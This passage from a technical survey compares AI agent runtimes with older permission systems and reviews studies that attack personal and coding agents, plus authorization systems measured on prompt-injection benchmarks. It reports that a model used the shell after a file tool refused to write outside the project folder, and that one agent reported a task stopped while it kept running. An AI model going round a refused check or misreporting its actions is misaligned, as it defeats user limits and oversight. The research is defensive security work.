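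In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues examined whether developers requested only the permissions their apps needed. To find out which functions required permissions, they modified Android to record each permission check and ran automated tests on 85% of its programming interface. They identified 1,259 such functions, while the official documentation listed only 78. Their analysis program, Stowaway, then compared the functions an app could use with the permissions it requested.

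The researchers collected 964 apps, set 24 aside for testing and training Stowaway, and checked its results by hand on 40 of the remaining 940. Three of its 42 warnings about those 40 apps (7%) were wrong. Among the other 900 apps, Stowaway reported unnecessary permissions in 323 (35.8%). The most reliable figure comes from the 795 apps whose code it could follow completely. It flagged 32.7% of these, or about 30% after adjusting for false warnings. Of the flagged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer.

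Many of the excess permissions came from misunderstandings. Of the apps that requested camera access unnecessarily, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which already had permission. Other developers followed wrong advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Developers also had a reason to request extra permissions from the start, because an update that added one would not install automatically.

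These results are much better than those for Firefox extensions, but the two studies measured different things. A Firefox extension received full authority whether or not it needed it. Felt and colleagues counted a permission as excessive only if the app's code did not use it, so Stowaway would not have flagged a torch app that read the user's contacts and sold them.

Stowaway would also be of little use for a general-purpose agent. An app's code shows most of what the app can do before anyone runs it. But an agent runtime's code contains functions for reading mail and running commands, so Stowaway would list both permissions as necessary, whatever job the agent was given.

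Android's enforcement is a more useful model. Android checks permissions in a separate system process, because an app can bypass any check in library code that runs inside the app. But Felt and colleagues noted that Android had no central policy for these checks and relied on developers to put one in each place that needed it. OpenClaw's layers have a similar weakness.

In 2015, Android 6.0 began asking users for sensitive permissions while an app was running, and users could refuse or revoke each one. An app could start with less authority and ask for more when a task required it. Felt and colleagues' figures describe the earlier system, so they do not show whether this change reduced excess permissions.

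### Connected apps and the Google Docs worm

An app connected to a cloud service runs on its maker's computers and uses a token to access the customer's account. It starts with no access, but the customer can grant it access to almost everything in the account through one consent screen.

On May 3, 2017, many Gmail users received an email from someone they knew, inviting them to open a shared document. The link led to Google's real consent page, where an app called "Google Docs" asked for permission to read, send, delete and manage their email and manage their contacts. The app had no connection with Google. Once a user agreed, the app sent the same invitation to their contacts.

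The attack worked without stealing passwords, and two-step login gave no protection, because users had logged in correctly and approved the request themselves. Google stopped it within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion users at the time, so that could still mean about a million people. Google had more control over this platform than Microsoft had over macros, because it could cancel every copy of the token at once.

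Google then tightened its checks on new apps and added stronger warnings about unverified ones. From 2019, it required many apps with broad access to Gmail to pass a security assessment.

Microsoft put deceptive consent requests at 0.0005% of recorded attacks on accounts from April to June 2025, or one in 200,000. Attempts to guess passwords made up more than 97%. These figures count attacks regardless of the damage. Most password guesses fail, while one approved app can read a whole mailbox for months. The figures also exclude the danger from legitimate apps such as Drift, whose tokens customers had granted willingly. In the same report, Microsoft warns that organisations often give apps and automated services high privileges with weak security controls.

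### The Capital One breach

The 2019 data theft from Capital One, a US bank, is the closest precedent for a compromised agent with broad authority. The bank rented servers and storage from Amazon, and one server ran a web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website. The server had a role, like those that customers attach to Code Interpreter, and programs on the server could obtain the role's credentials from an internal Amazon service. At the time, this service accepted requests from the server without further proof.

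The FBI's account, *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), describes a misconfigured firewall that let an outsider's commands reach the server, but does not name the technique. Amazon later told Senator Ron Wyden that it believed the intruder had used server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request on their behalf. Here the server requested its own credentials and passed them to the intruder.

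The firewall was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. The server was entitled to the credentials, but Amazon's check did not establish who had initiated the request. Coming from the server was enough for a request to gain access, which is the ambient authority that Miller and colleagues criticised.

The attack grew in the same rounds as the blast-radius count:

| Round | What the intruder could do | What would have prevented it |
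|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send requests through the firewall's server | A correct firewall configuration |
| 1 | Obtain credentials for the server's role | A credential service that required further proof |
| 2 | List more than 700 storage folders and copy files from some of them | A role limited to the firewall's work |

The copied files totaled nearly 30 gigabytes and included credit card applications from about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada, according to Krebs on Security (2019). Martini reports that the files contained about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

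There is good evidence that the role was too broad. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not normally list storage folders. Between January 1 and July 20, the role accessed one of the stolen files only on the day the intruder copied it. A firewall has no obvious reason to read credit card applications. If the role had lacked permission to read them, the same flaw and stolen credentials would not have exposed them.

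Encryption did not make up for the excess authority. Capital One had encrypted its data, but said that the intruder's access also allowed decryption. Most Social Security numbers remained protected because the bank had separately replaced them with substitute values. Martini believed that some of the commands came through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. A network rule like Okta's, accepting the credentials only from the bank's own addresses, would probably have blocked those requests.

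An intruder first copied Capital One's data on March 22, 2019. The company investigated almost four months later, after a stranger emailed on July 17 to say that some of its data appeared to be on GitHub. In June 2022, a jury convicted the intruder, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer. SANS (2022) reported that Thompson had scanned for misconfigured Amazon accounts like Capital One's and taken data from at least 30 organisations.

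Amazon said that the intruder had not exploited a vulnerability in its systems, according to American Banker's *Capital One systems breached by Seattle woman, U.S. says*. That was consistent with the credential service's design, but the design made a mistake in a customer's firewall much more serious. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a version of the service that requires a program to obtain a session token before it can ask for credentials, a step that attackers cannot complete through many request-forgery flaws. Customers had to choose to enforce it, and Amazon made it standard on new types of server only from 2024.

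This change makes credentials harder to steal, but each customer still has to narrow the role. The firewall was an easier case than most agents because its job was fixed. Listing every folder was unusual for a firewall, but an agent might do it for the first time because an employee has asked it to find an old invoice.

### How far the comparison extends to agents

| Platform | Default authority of added code | Who writes the code | Is behaviour fixed at installation? | Can data act as instructions? | Who can impose a reform? |
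|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | The user's full authority, once enabled | Anyone who can send a document | Largely, though a macro can download more code | Yes, but Office can identify the macro | Microsoft |
| ActiveX controls | The user's full authority | Any software publisher | Until an update, though web pages choose how to call it | Mainly through a flaw or an unsafe control | Microsoft |
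| Browser extensions | The user's full authority in old Firefox; listed permissions in Chrome | Mostly outside developers | Largely, until an update | Mainly through a flaw | Browser makers |
| Mobile apps | The app's own files and approved permissions | Mostly outside developers | Largely, until an update | Mainly through a flaw | Google and Apple |
| Connected cloud services | Whatever the token or role allows | Outside companies or the customer | No, the operator can change the service | Mainly through a flaw, as at Capital One | The cloud provider, though customers set many limits |
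| Agent runtimes | Often all the authority of the user who started them | The runtime's developers, skill authors and the model | No, it depends on each request and what the model reads | Yes, in normal use, and no reliable test identifies them | Each project for its own version, and each service for its tokens |

Agents most resemble these earlier platforms in the damage an ordinary flaw can do. Old Firefox extensions, ActiveX controls and many agents all started with the user's full authority, so a small mistake could expose everything the user could access. The Chrome measurements give good reason to expect that narrower permissions will help agents too. They also suggest that optional protection will not work well. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and its users are unlikely to be more careful than the extension developers who ignored two simple precautions.

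The comparison is weaker where instructions arrive as ordinary text. Microsoft could block macros because Office can separate a macro from the rest of a document. An agent runtime could label a customer's email as coming from outside, but it could not remove every harmful instruction while leaving the information intact. Blocking the whole email would stop the assistant from handling complaints. Limits on the assistant's authority still work here, so the extension and Capital One cases are more useful precedents than the macro block.

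Another fair objection is that a single gatekeeper imposed most of the successful reforms. Google could make every Chrome extension follow new rules and could cancel the worm's tokens in an hour. Nobody has that power over open-source agents. OpenClaw already has many derivatives, and if the project made its sandbox compulsory, users who disliked it could switch to a derivative without one.

This is an obstacle, but open-source software can have strong defaults. Android was open source and isolated every app from the beginning. Most people use the version they download unchanged, so OpenClaw's maintainers could protect many users by turning the sandbox on by default, even if others turned it off. Having a gatekeeper doesn't guarantee quick reform either. Microsoft took more than 20 years to block internet macros and then briefly reversed the change after complaints, while Amazon left its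 safer credential service optional for years.

Some of an agent's authority comes from companies that can limit it. Google decides which permissions a Gmail token can carry, and a payment provider can offer a key that only allows small refunds. These limits apply to every runtime, including modified copies of OpenClaw. They don't protect the files and programs on the user's own computer, where the operating system's maker is best placed to impose limits.

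## Systematic comparisons of agents with operating systems

An operating system lets programs share a computer and controls what each can use. Agent runtimes now do similar work, and two 2026 studies compare them with operating systems. Pirch and colleagues asked which operating-system defences could protect personal agents such as OpenClaw, then attacked four of these agents to see which defences worked. Li and colleagues, in *Ring-0 by Default*, checked coding agents for each mechanism on a list drawn from operating-system textbooks. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, normally reserved for the core of the operating system.

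### Two maps of the same software

That core, called the kernel, controls the hardware. Ordinary programs run with fewer rights and use system calls to request a file or a network connection from the kernel.

Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel. Users fall for phishing and install malware, so an operating system should limit the damage whatever they do. The runtime should likewise enforce its rules whatever the model outputs.

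Li and colleagues treat the model and the text it reads as the processor, which they leave out of their map, and the software around the model as the operating system. They count an agent as an operating system if it shares the computer's resources among several activities, requires those activities to use its tools to reach them, and keeps information that affects later sessions. A chatbot does none of these things, while the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) do all three, as do the open platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT.

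| Part of the agent | Role in Pirch and colleagues' map | Role in Li and colleagues' map |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Untrusted user | Processor |
| Runtime | Kernel | The operating system itself |
| Tools | System calls | System calls |
| Skills | Programs | Installable packages |
| Text the model is reading | Memory | Part of the processor |
| Choice of what to do next | Timers that start tasks | The model |

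*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also compares the model to a processor, but quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2023 description of language models as "the kernel process of a new operating system." Every other part of a computer has to trust the kernel, so if the model is the kernel, no other part can check it. A model may obey instructions in a stranger's email, so it is safer to treat it as an untrusted user.

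The two studies also examine isolation in different places, so their findings are compatible. Pirch and colleagues found no process isolation in any of their four agents, but they were referring to the model's input, where the outputs of different tools sit together. Li and colleagues list separate memory for each program among the few mechanisms that agents have kept intact, referring to the computer's own memory, which the host operating system still divides between programs.

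### Defences that transfer and defences that do not

Pirch and colleagues reviewed nine kinds of operating-system defence and concluded that some, such as sandboxing and network filtering, transfer directly to agents, while others need adapting, and that some agent abilities have no secure form yet. A network filter has to cover every outbound channel, including email and chat, or an attacker will use the one it misses.

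They don't sort all nine, but their discussion suggests where several others belong. Process isolation needs adapting to divide the model's input. A runtime could start each tool call with a fresh input that holds only the data for that step, and pass results on through a defined channel. Permissions also need adapting. A skill could declare the permissions it needs, as a mobile app does, and the runtime could refuse anything else, so that a weather skill can't read email. Only the runtime should be able to add log entries, and existing entries should stay unchanged. Logs also need restricted read access because they may contain private messages.

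Data execution prevention is the defence with no secure equivalent for AI agents. It lets a computer mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there, even if an attacker has put a program in it. A language model's input has no such division between data and instructions, so Pirch and colleagues recommend enforcing the rules outside the model.

Li and colleagues drew their list from operating-system textbooks rather than from known attacks, so it could include protections that no agent developer had thought of. The list has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, networking and time. They looked for an agent counterpart to each mechanism in product documentation, source code and earlier research, and gave each mechanism one of five verdicts.

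| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | Reading a file |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection relies on the model or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | Keeping file access inside a project folder |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running programs |
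| Novel | A problem that operating systems do not have | 9 | Units of model use that also cost money |

The counts for the first four verdicts add up to 116. Nine mechanisms are labelled "novel" in addition to another verdict. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the user sees a protection and may rely on it.

Agents have most of an operating system's functions but few of its protections. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four sit between the agent and the host computer rather than inside the agent. Li and colleagues argue that operating systems gained their protections because developers assumed any program might be hostile, whereas agent developers treated the model as a cooperative part of the product.

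### Sixteen attacks on four personal agents

Pirch and colleagues chose the most popular agent from each of four types. OpenClaw has the broadest range of features, IronClaw is designed primarily for security, and Nanobot has a small codebase. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every test. A monitor in the host's kernel recorded what the agent did, so the results did not depend on what the agent reported. Eleven of the 16 attacks began with a message from someone allowed to chat with the agent, and the other five with a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table leaves out attacks on features that an agent lacked.

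| Boundary tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which programs the tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the host, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
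| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The comparison of OpenClaw with NemoClaw is the most useful, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw with a barrier around it. The barrier stopped five attacks, four on the host and one on web access. It stopped no attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory, which are all inside the barrier. This was not a controlled experiment, because the two agents used different chat services and settings, but the pattern is what one would expect from a sandbox around the whole agent.

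With its sandbox switched on, Nanobot resisted all five attacks on the host. Its developers recommend the sandbox but leave it off by default, which leaves many users with less protection than the table indicates. IronClaw's total is low partly because it lacks the features that four of the attacks target.

In every agent studied, one user could obtain another user's private data. According to OpenClaw's documentation, everyone who can message an assistant shares its authority, so some of the 16 attacks tested a protection that OpenClaw never promised. Pirch and colleagues reply that an agent should be safe by default, without expert configuration.

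The totals also depend on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, which anyone can download. When the researchers repeated the attacks unchanged on OpenClaw with other models, 11 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. IronClaw's total changed only with GPT-5.5, falling from seven to six.

An OpenClaw owner with a stronger model was therefore safer from these particular attacks than the score of 16 implies. But the runtime was the same in every test and had let all 16 attacks through with Qwen, so the difference came from the models' behaviour, not a boundary in OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues think better-written attacks might have succeeded, and a simple change did overcome Gemini 2.5 Pro's one refusal on IronClaw.

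### A check in one tool and a check on the whole process

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they expected to have tighter controls. Li and colleagues tested three such agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, mainly to find where each boundary was enforced.

A runtime can put a rule inside a single tool. For example, its file-writing tool might refuse to write outside the project folder. The operating system can instead apply the rule to the whole process (the running program and any other programs it starts), so that the rule holds whichever tool the agent uses.

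Let Rᵢ be the set of resource-action pairs that tool i can reach, and let F be the pairs the user wants to forbid. If only the first tool has a check, the agent can still reach

(R₁ \ F) ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

where "\ F" means "without the pairs in F". If the check covers the whole process, the agent can reach

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) \ F

The two sets are equal only if no other tool can reach anything in F. An agent with a shell rarely meets that condition, because a shell can normally do almost anything the user's account can.

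To test this, Li and colleagues ran the agents in containers without internet access. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the runtime itself would block an action. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol made the decisions. The researchers tested several permission modes, including a "bypass" mode in which the user gives up most of the usual safeguards.

| Boundary | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
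|---|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the project folder | User's approval, but no check in bypass mode | Operating-system sandbox, but no check in bypass mode | Check in the file tool, even in bypass mode, but not in the shell |
| Reaching an internal network address | Check in the web-fetching tool, but not in the shell | No web-fetching tool, and no check in the shell | Check in the web-fetching tool, but not in the shell |
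| Changing the agent's own settings file | Possible in bypass mode | Possible in bypass mode | Possible in bypass mode and in the mode that accepts edits |

Gemini CLI shows the difference most clearly. Its file tool had the strictest check of the three, but in all five runs with the real model, the file ended up outside the project folder. In four of those runs, the file tool refused and the model then used the shell. Nobody had attacked the agent. The model was looking for another way to finish its task, much as Claude did on the websites in Anthropic's October report.

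Codex CLI's normal modes have a process-level check. OpenAI's documentation says that the operating system enforces a sandbox, which by default blocks network access and limits writing to the active workspace. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how the sandbox uses features built into macOS and Linux. The network result for Codex CLI therefore presumably applies only when the user has relaxed these defaults.

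The results for bypass mode are less surprising than they look, because a user who picks that mode has asked for fewer checks. Neither coding agents nor personal agents were consistently better. Codex CLI has stricter defaults than OpenClaw, but a check inside one of its tools left the same gap as OpenClaw's filtering of tools by name.

Process-level enforcement covers only what runs inside the process. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of OpenFang, a runtime that checks permissions for every agent it hosts but cannot check the tool calls of agents that connect from elsewhere. *AgentKernel* proposes replacing optional services with a layer that no agent could bypass. Even such a layer would have difficulty controlling the shop's refunds if it could inspect only the connection to the payment provider, because correct and incorrect refunds use the same connection. The limit on the amount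 therefore has to come from the token or from a check on the contents of the request.

### Records, clocks and sub-agents

The rest of Li and colleagues' thirteen experiments examined what agents rely on and pass on. All three coding agents save a transcript of each session so that the user can resume it later, but none checked whether anyone had changed the file. In all 24 runs, the agent restored an altered record in the right format as if the user had written it. Making such a change requires access to the user's files, so an outsider could not use this weakness to gain initial access. But Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, so an agent misled once could carry the false instruction into later sessions. This also makes the transcript poor evidence for anyone investigating an incident.

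Li and colleagues had predicted that an agent would get back its earlier permission mode when resumed. It did not, so resuming was safer in this respect than they had expected.

Their prediction that any text could mislead an agent about the date also needed correcting. Such an error would matter if the agent had to decide whether a certificate had expired. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the model checked the computer's clock, but a false time from a tool misled it in all 15 runs.

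In all 45 runs, sub-agents could write outside the project folder if and only if their parent agents could, so the coding agents passed on their authority without reducing it. Not all of the agents could reliably stop background tasks. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task while the program was still running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. Codex CLI stopped the right program every time.

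In some experiments, the model compensated for a missing safeguard. Most of the file-writing tools would overwrite a change that someone else had just made, but the real model kept the change in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file first. It protected secrets less consistently. Under all three agents, one program could read secrets held by another program of the same user. When the researchers asked the model to read such a secret, it displayed the value in nine of 15 runs, five with Codex CLI and four with Claude Code, but hid it in every run with Gemini CLI.

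The thirteen experiments covered 25 of the 116 mechanisms. Sixteen behaved as the analysis had predicted, and seven needed a more precise description. The other two, labels that identify a running task and labels that show which agent sent a message, were reclassified from missing to degraded. Both exist, but a task's label may not refer to the program doing the work, and in Codex CLI a sub-agent could imitate another sender's label.

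Li and colleagues did few runs, and five successes in five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, so they report only that they saw no exception. The scripted runs are stronger evidence because the runtime's own code determines their results.

### What the counts can support

The two studies used different agents and methods but reached the same main conclusion, that neither prompt text nor the model's good behaviour can enforce a boundary, so the check has to sit outside the model and cover every route to the resource. Zhang and colleagues found that all stages of a local runtime share the same privileges on the host, which supports this conclusion. Li and colleagues add that having one model check another only partly solves the problem. When the monitoring models in Claude Code and Codex CLI failed to give a usable reply, both agents blocked the action, which is the safe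 response. But the monitors also read text that the agent had written, so a misled agent might mislead its monitor too, a possibility the researchers did not test.

The figure of 65 missing mechanisms is much weaker evidence of danger, because it counts absences and Li and colleagues did not measure how often attacks succeed. Some absences, such as the lack of a debugger, are inconvenient but would hardly help an attacker get into someone's mailbox. A few appear twice, such as crash reports, which are missing under both "lifecycle" and "observability". Dividing the textbook mechanisms differently would also change the total.

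The researchers also assigned the verdicts themselves. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms they relied on their own reading of documentation and design, with no experiment or cited measurement. They estimate that if those 84 changed as often as the tested ones did, at least half of all 116 would still be missing. That is slightly optimistic. Of the 13 tested mechanisms that they had first judged missing, two turned out to exist in some form, or 15%. At that rate, about eight of the 54 untested "missing" verdicts would change too:

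65 − 0.15 × 54 ≈ 57

That is 49% of the list. Neither estimate is precise, because the researchers deliberately tested mechanisms whose presence was unclear from documentation. Still, about half of the textbook mechanisms probably have no counterpart in these agents.

A sandbox around the whole agent makes some of the gaps less urgent. If a coding agent works in a disposable container that holds one project and no credentials, a missing limit on file size lets it fill only that container, and a failed file check exposes only that project. Li and colleagues are right that an outer sandbox changes none of their verdicts about the inside of the agent, but it can greatly change the consequences of the gaps they found.

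A container provides less protection when an agent serves several people or holds logins for outside services. NemoClaw's container protected the host but left users able to read one another's data. In the shop's case, a container could keep the assistant away from the backups, but the assistant would still need a payment key inside the container or access to a service that uses the key. For such agents, the most important protections inside the container are a separate session for each person and narrow permissions for each task.

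Li and colleagues rank the gaps by how many mechanisms each one covers. Their highest priorities are a way to undo a half-finished task and a log that the agent cannot alter. A privilege boundary inside the agent is in the second group. The case reports suggest that the privilege boundary should rank higher. Better logs would have helped investigators, but the harm in the Salesloft Drift theft and the AWS demonstration depended on how much the stolen credentials allowed. Many of those actions could not have been undone, because nobody can take back stolen data once it has been copied.

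### Changes since the tests

Both groups reported their findings to the developers. OpenClaw's developers have fixed many flaws since the version that Pirch and colleagues tested in spring 2026, but they still leave the sandbox off by default, which accounted for much of OpenClaw's poor result.

The coding agents change almost daily. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that blocks Claude Code's three file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every permission mode. The setting works like the check in Gemini CLI's file tool and has the same limit, since it applies only to those three tools and not to the shell. In November, Anthropic also fixed a gap in the shell's own path checks, which had recognised two commands for copying and moving files in one form but not another.

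Claude Code already had a stronger kind of control for secrets. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.187* lists a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading credential files and secret environment variables. The setting applies to any program the agent runs in the sandbox, but only if the user has turned the sandbox on.

Codex CLI had moved from the tested version, 0.160.0, to 0.169.1 by November 18, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Nobody has published a repeat of the thirteen experiments on the newer versions, so it is unclear whether the agents now check a saved session before loading it, or whether Claude Code's stop command now ends the program it reports as stopped.

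## Experiments that authorise each tool call

A check outside the model may establish only that the shop's assistant is allowed to use the refund tool, or it may also establish that the assistant is allowed to refund this amount to this customer. Since 2025 several groups have built systems that check individual tool calls, and some have measured how many attacks get through and how much ordinary work the agents still finish.

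### Access to a tool and permission for a call

In a June 2026 paper, Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" for a limit on which tools an agent can use, and "per-call authorization" for a decision about one particular call. Mellafe Zuvic audited three sets of software for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The audit looked for a fixed rule that checks the values in each call before the tool runs and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three let developers limit the tools, but none checks the values by default.

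Stripe's toolkit, for example, lets a developer choose which actions the agent may take, and a restricted Stripe key limits which parts of the account the agent can reach. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies. Stripe's own servers may make further checks, which the audit did not cover. Developers can also add an approval step themselves, so Mellafe Zuvic treats the finding as a weak default and does not report a vulnerability in any of the products.

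In a demonstration, LangChain ran a scripted call that changed a mock merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, blocked the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list. It also blocked 48 prepared attacks and 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again, and it allowed ten legitimate calls. ScopeGate is a short program with no language model in it, but the prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version that let a special value meaning "not a number" pass the check on the maximum for each payment.

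Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found similar defaults by running a test in LangGraph and inspecting the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, do somewhat better because they tie each token to one server, but they don't narrow an agent's authority when it delegates to another agent.

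### A refund token from issue to revocation

Dantuluri and Sundi's remedy is a broker, a program that issues and checks capability tokens. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a similar system that splits these jobs between two programs. The example below combines features of both designs. A customer has bought five $40 lamps in separate orders and reports that two arrived broken, including the one in order 1042.

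1. An employee opens the complaint and asks the assistant to settle it. The assistant requests permission from the broker to issue refunds.
2. The broker compares the request with the shop's policy and issues a token. It permits refunds to this customer only, up to $80 in total, for the next ten minutes. The broker signs the token, so any change to its terms makes it invalid.
3. The assistant sends the token with each refund call. The broker checks the signature, the time, the customer and the amount still available, then makes the payment with the shop's payment key. The assistant never has that key.
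4. The assistant leaves order 1042 to a sub-agent. The broker issues a narrower token for one refund of that order, up to $40, within two minutes.
5. If the employee discovers that the complaint is false, the broker cancels the assistant's token. The sub-agent's token then fails too, because the broker checks every token from which it came.

Cancelling the token stops further refunds but does not recover money already paid.

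The sub-agent's authority must be a subset of the assistant's. AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, enforces this with five conditions:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The letters stand for the action, the resource, the number of calls, the expiry time and the number of further delegations allowed. The marked letters belong to the sub-agent's token. Because the resource must stay the same, AgentCap could give the sub-agent fewer calls and less time, but it could not narrow a token that covers all the customer's orders to one that covers only order 1042. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can add such a restriction.

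The subset rule applies to each token separately, so the broker has to subtract every refund from one shared total. If it counted the sub-agent's $40 separately from the assistant's $80, the two could refund $120 between them.

The rule also doesn't specify how narrow the sub-agent's token should be. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which the model that delegates a task also proposes how much authority to pass on. CapScope limits the authority for the whole task before the model reads any file or tool result, so a malicious file cannot raise the limit. But a misled model could still give a sub-agent all the authority within that limit.

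How much a thief can do with a stolen token depends on the token's limits and on whether the broker has bound it to its holder. To use a bound token, the holder must also prove its identity, usually with a private key that it never sends.

| Stolen credential | If anyone can use it | If it is bound to its holder |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's payment key | Refund any payment and change the payout bank account, until someone cancels the key | Nothing, unless the thief also has the holder's identity key |
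| The sub-agent's token | Refund order 1042 once, up to $40, within two minutes | Nothing, unless the thief also has the holder's identity key |

Narrow limits help even without binding. As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, the broker in one of their tests accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could present the victim's identity. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent does not need to steal its token. Binding does not help in that case, but the limits on order, amount and time still hold.

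### Four systems and their policies

Two earlier systems also control an agent's calls. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that online services already publish, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that a language model writes for each task.

| System | Who writes the policy | What the system enforces | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Online services define the permissions and the user approves them | The type of operation, such as reading mail | Artificial requests for ten real apps, with no measure of attack success |
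| Progent | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | The tool and its arguments | Two benchmarks of prompt injection |
| AgentCap | The researchers, by hand | The action, its stated purpose, earlier steps, the source of sensitive values, the number of calls and the time | Two benchmarks of prompt injection and five small scenarios |
| Delegation broker | Whoever delegates the task | The tool and resource named in the token, its holder and its expiry | Scripted attacks and random delegations, with no live model |

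MiniScope receives the agent's plan for a task and looks for the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers it:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), with at least one chosen scope covering each planned call

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, and cost(s) is the number of operations the scope allows. The user can then approve the chosen scopes once, for the session, or permanently. A scope that only deletes files has the same cost as one that only reads them, although developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of permissions may both be sufficient even though neither contains the other.

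MiniScope works out the least privilege that the agent's plan needs, which may be more than the user's request needs. If an email has led the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. A user who has already chosen "Always allow" for that permission is not asked. MiniScope also ignores the arguments of a call, so permission to send Slack messages normally covers every recipient in the workspace.

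Progent's rules do cover arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages to Alice and to nobody else. A model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read any outside material, and an ordinary program enforces them. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise Progent applies it automatically. If A(Pᵢ) is the set of calls that policy Pᵢ allows, then between approvals

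A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

AgentCap's policies can require one step before another, such as a balance check before a payment, and can forbid an agent from holding two dangerous permissions at once. AgentCap also tracks where sensitive values come from. If an account number appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted, it blocks payments to that account. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES apply this kind of tracking more widely.

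AgentCap gives each agent a trust score as well, and every refusal lowers the score by 30%. This could create a problem of its own. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example banking policy, a payment requires a score of at least 0.8, which is also the default starting score. A single refusal lowers the score to 0.56. Each normal action then closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs n normal actions before it can pay anyone again, where

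0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2

The smallest such n is 79. An outsider could therefore stop an agent from making payments for some time by sending an email that triggers one refused call.

### Results for attacks and completed work

The main benchmark for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. It places malicious instructions in material the agent has to read, then records whether the agent follows them and whether it finishes the user's task. Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

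These results provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, because Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by approving every proposed expansion automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing in those runs. The reduction came from the rules the model wrote. The first set of rules, with no later changes, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so this reviewer would have had few to review.

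Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 AgentDojo attacks and 1,054 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent. They also ran Progent on the same AgentDojo attacks.

| System and benchmark | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the system | User tasks completed under attack, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
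| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
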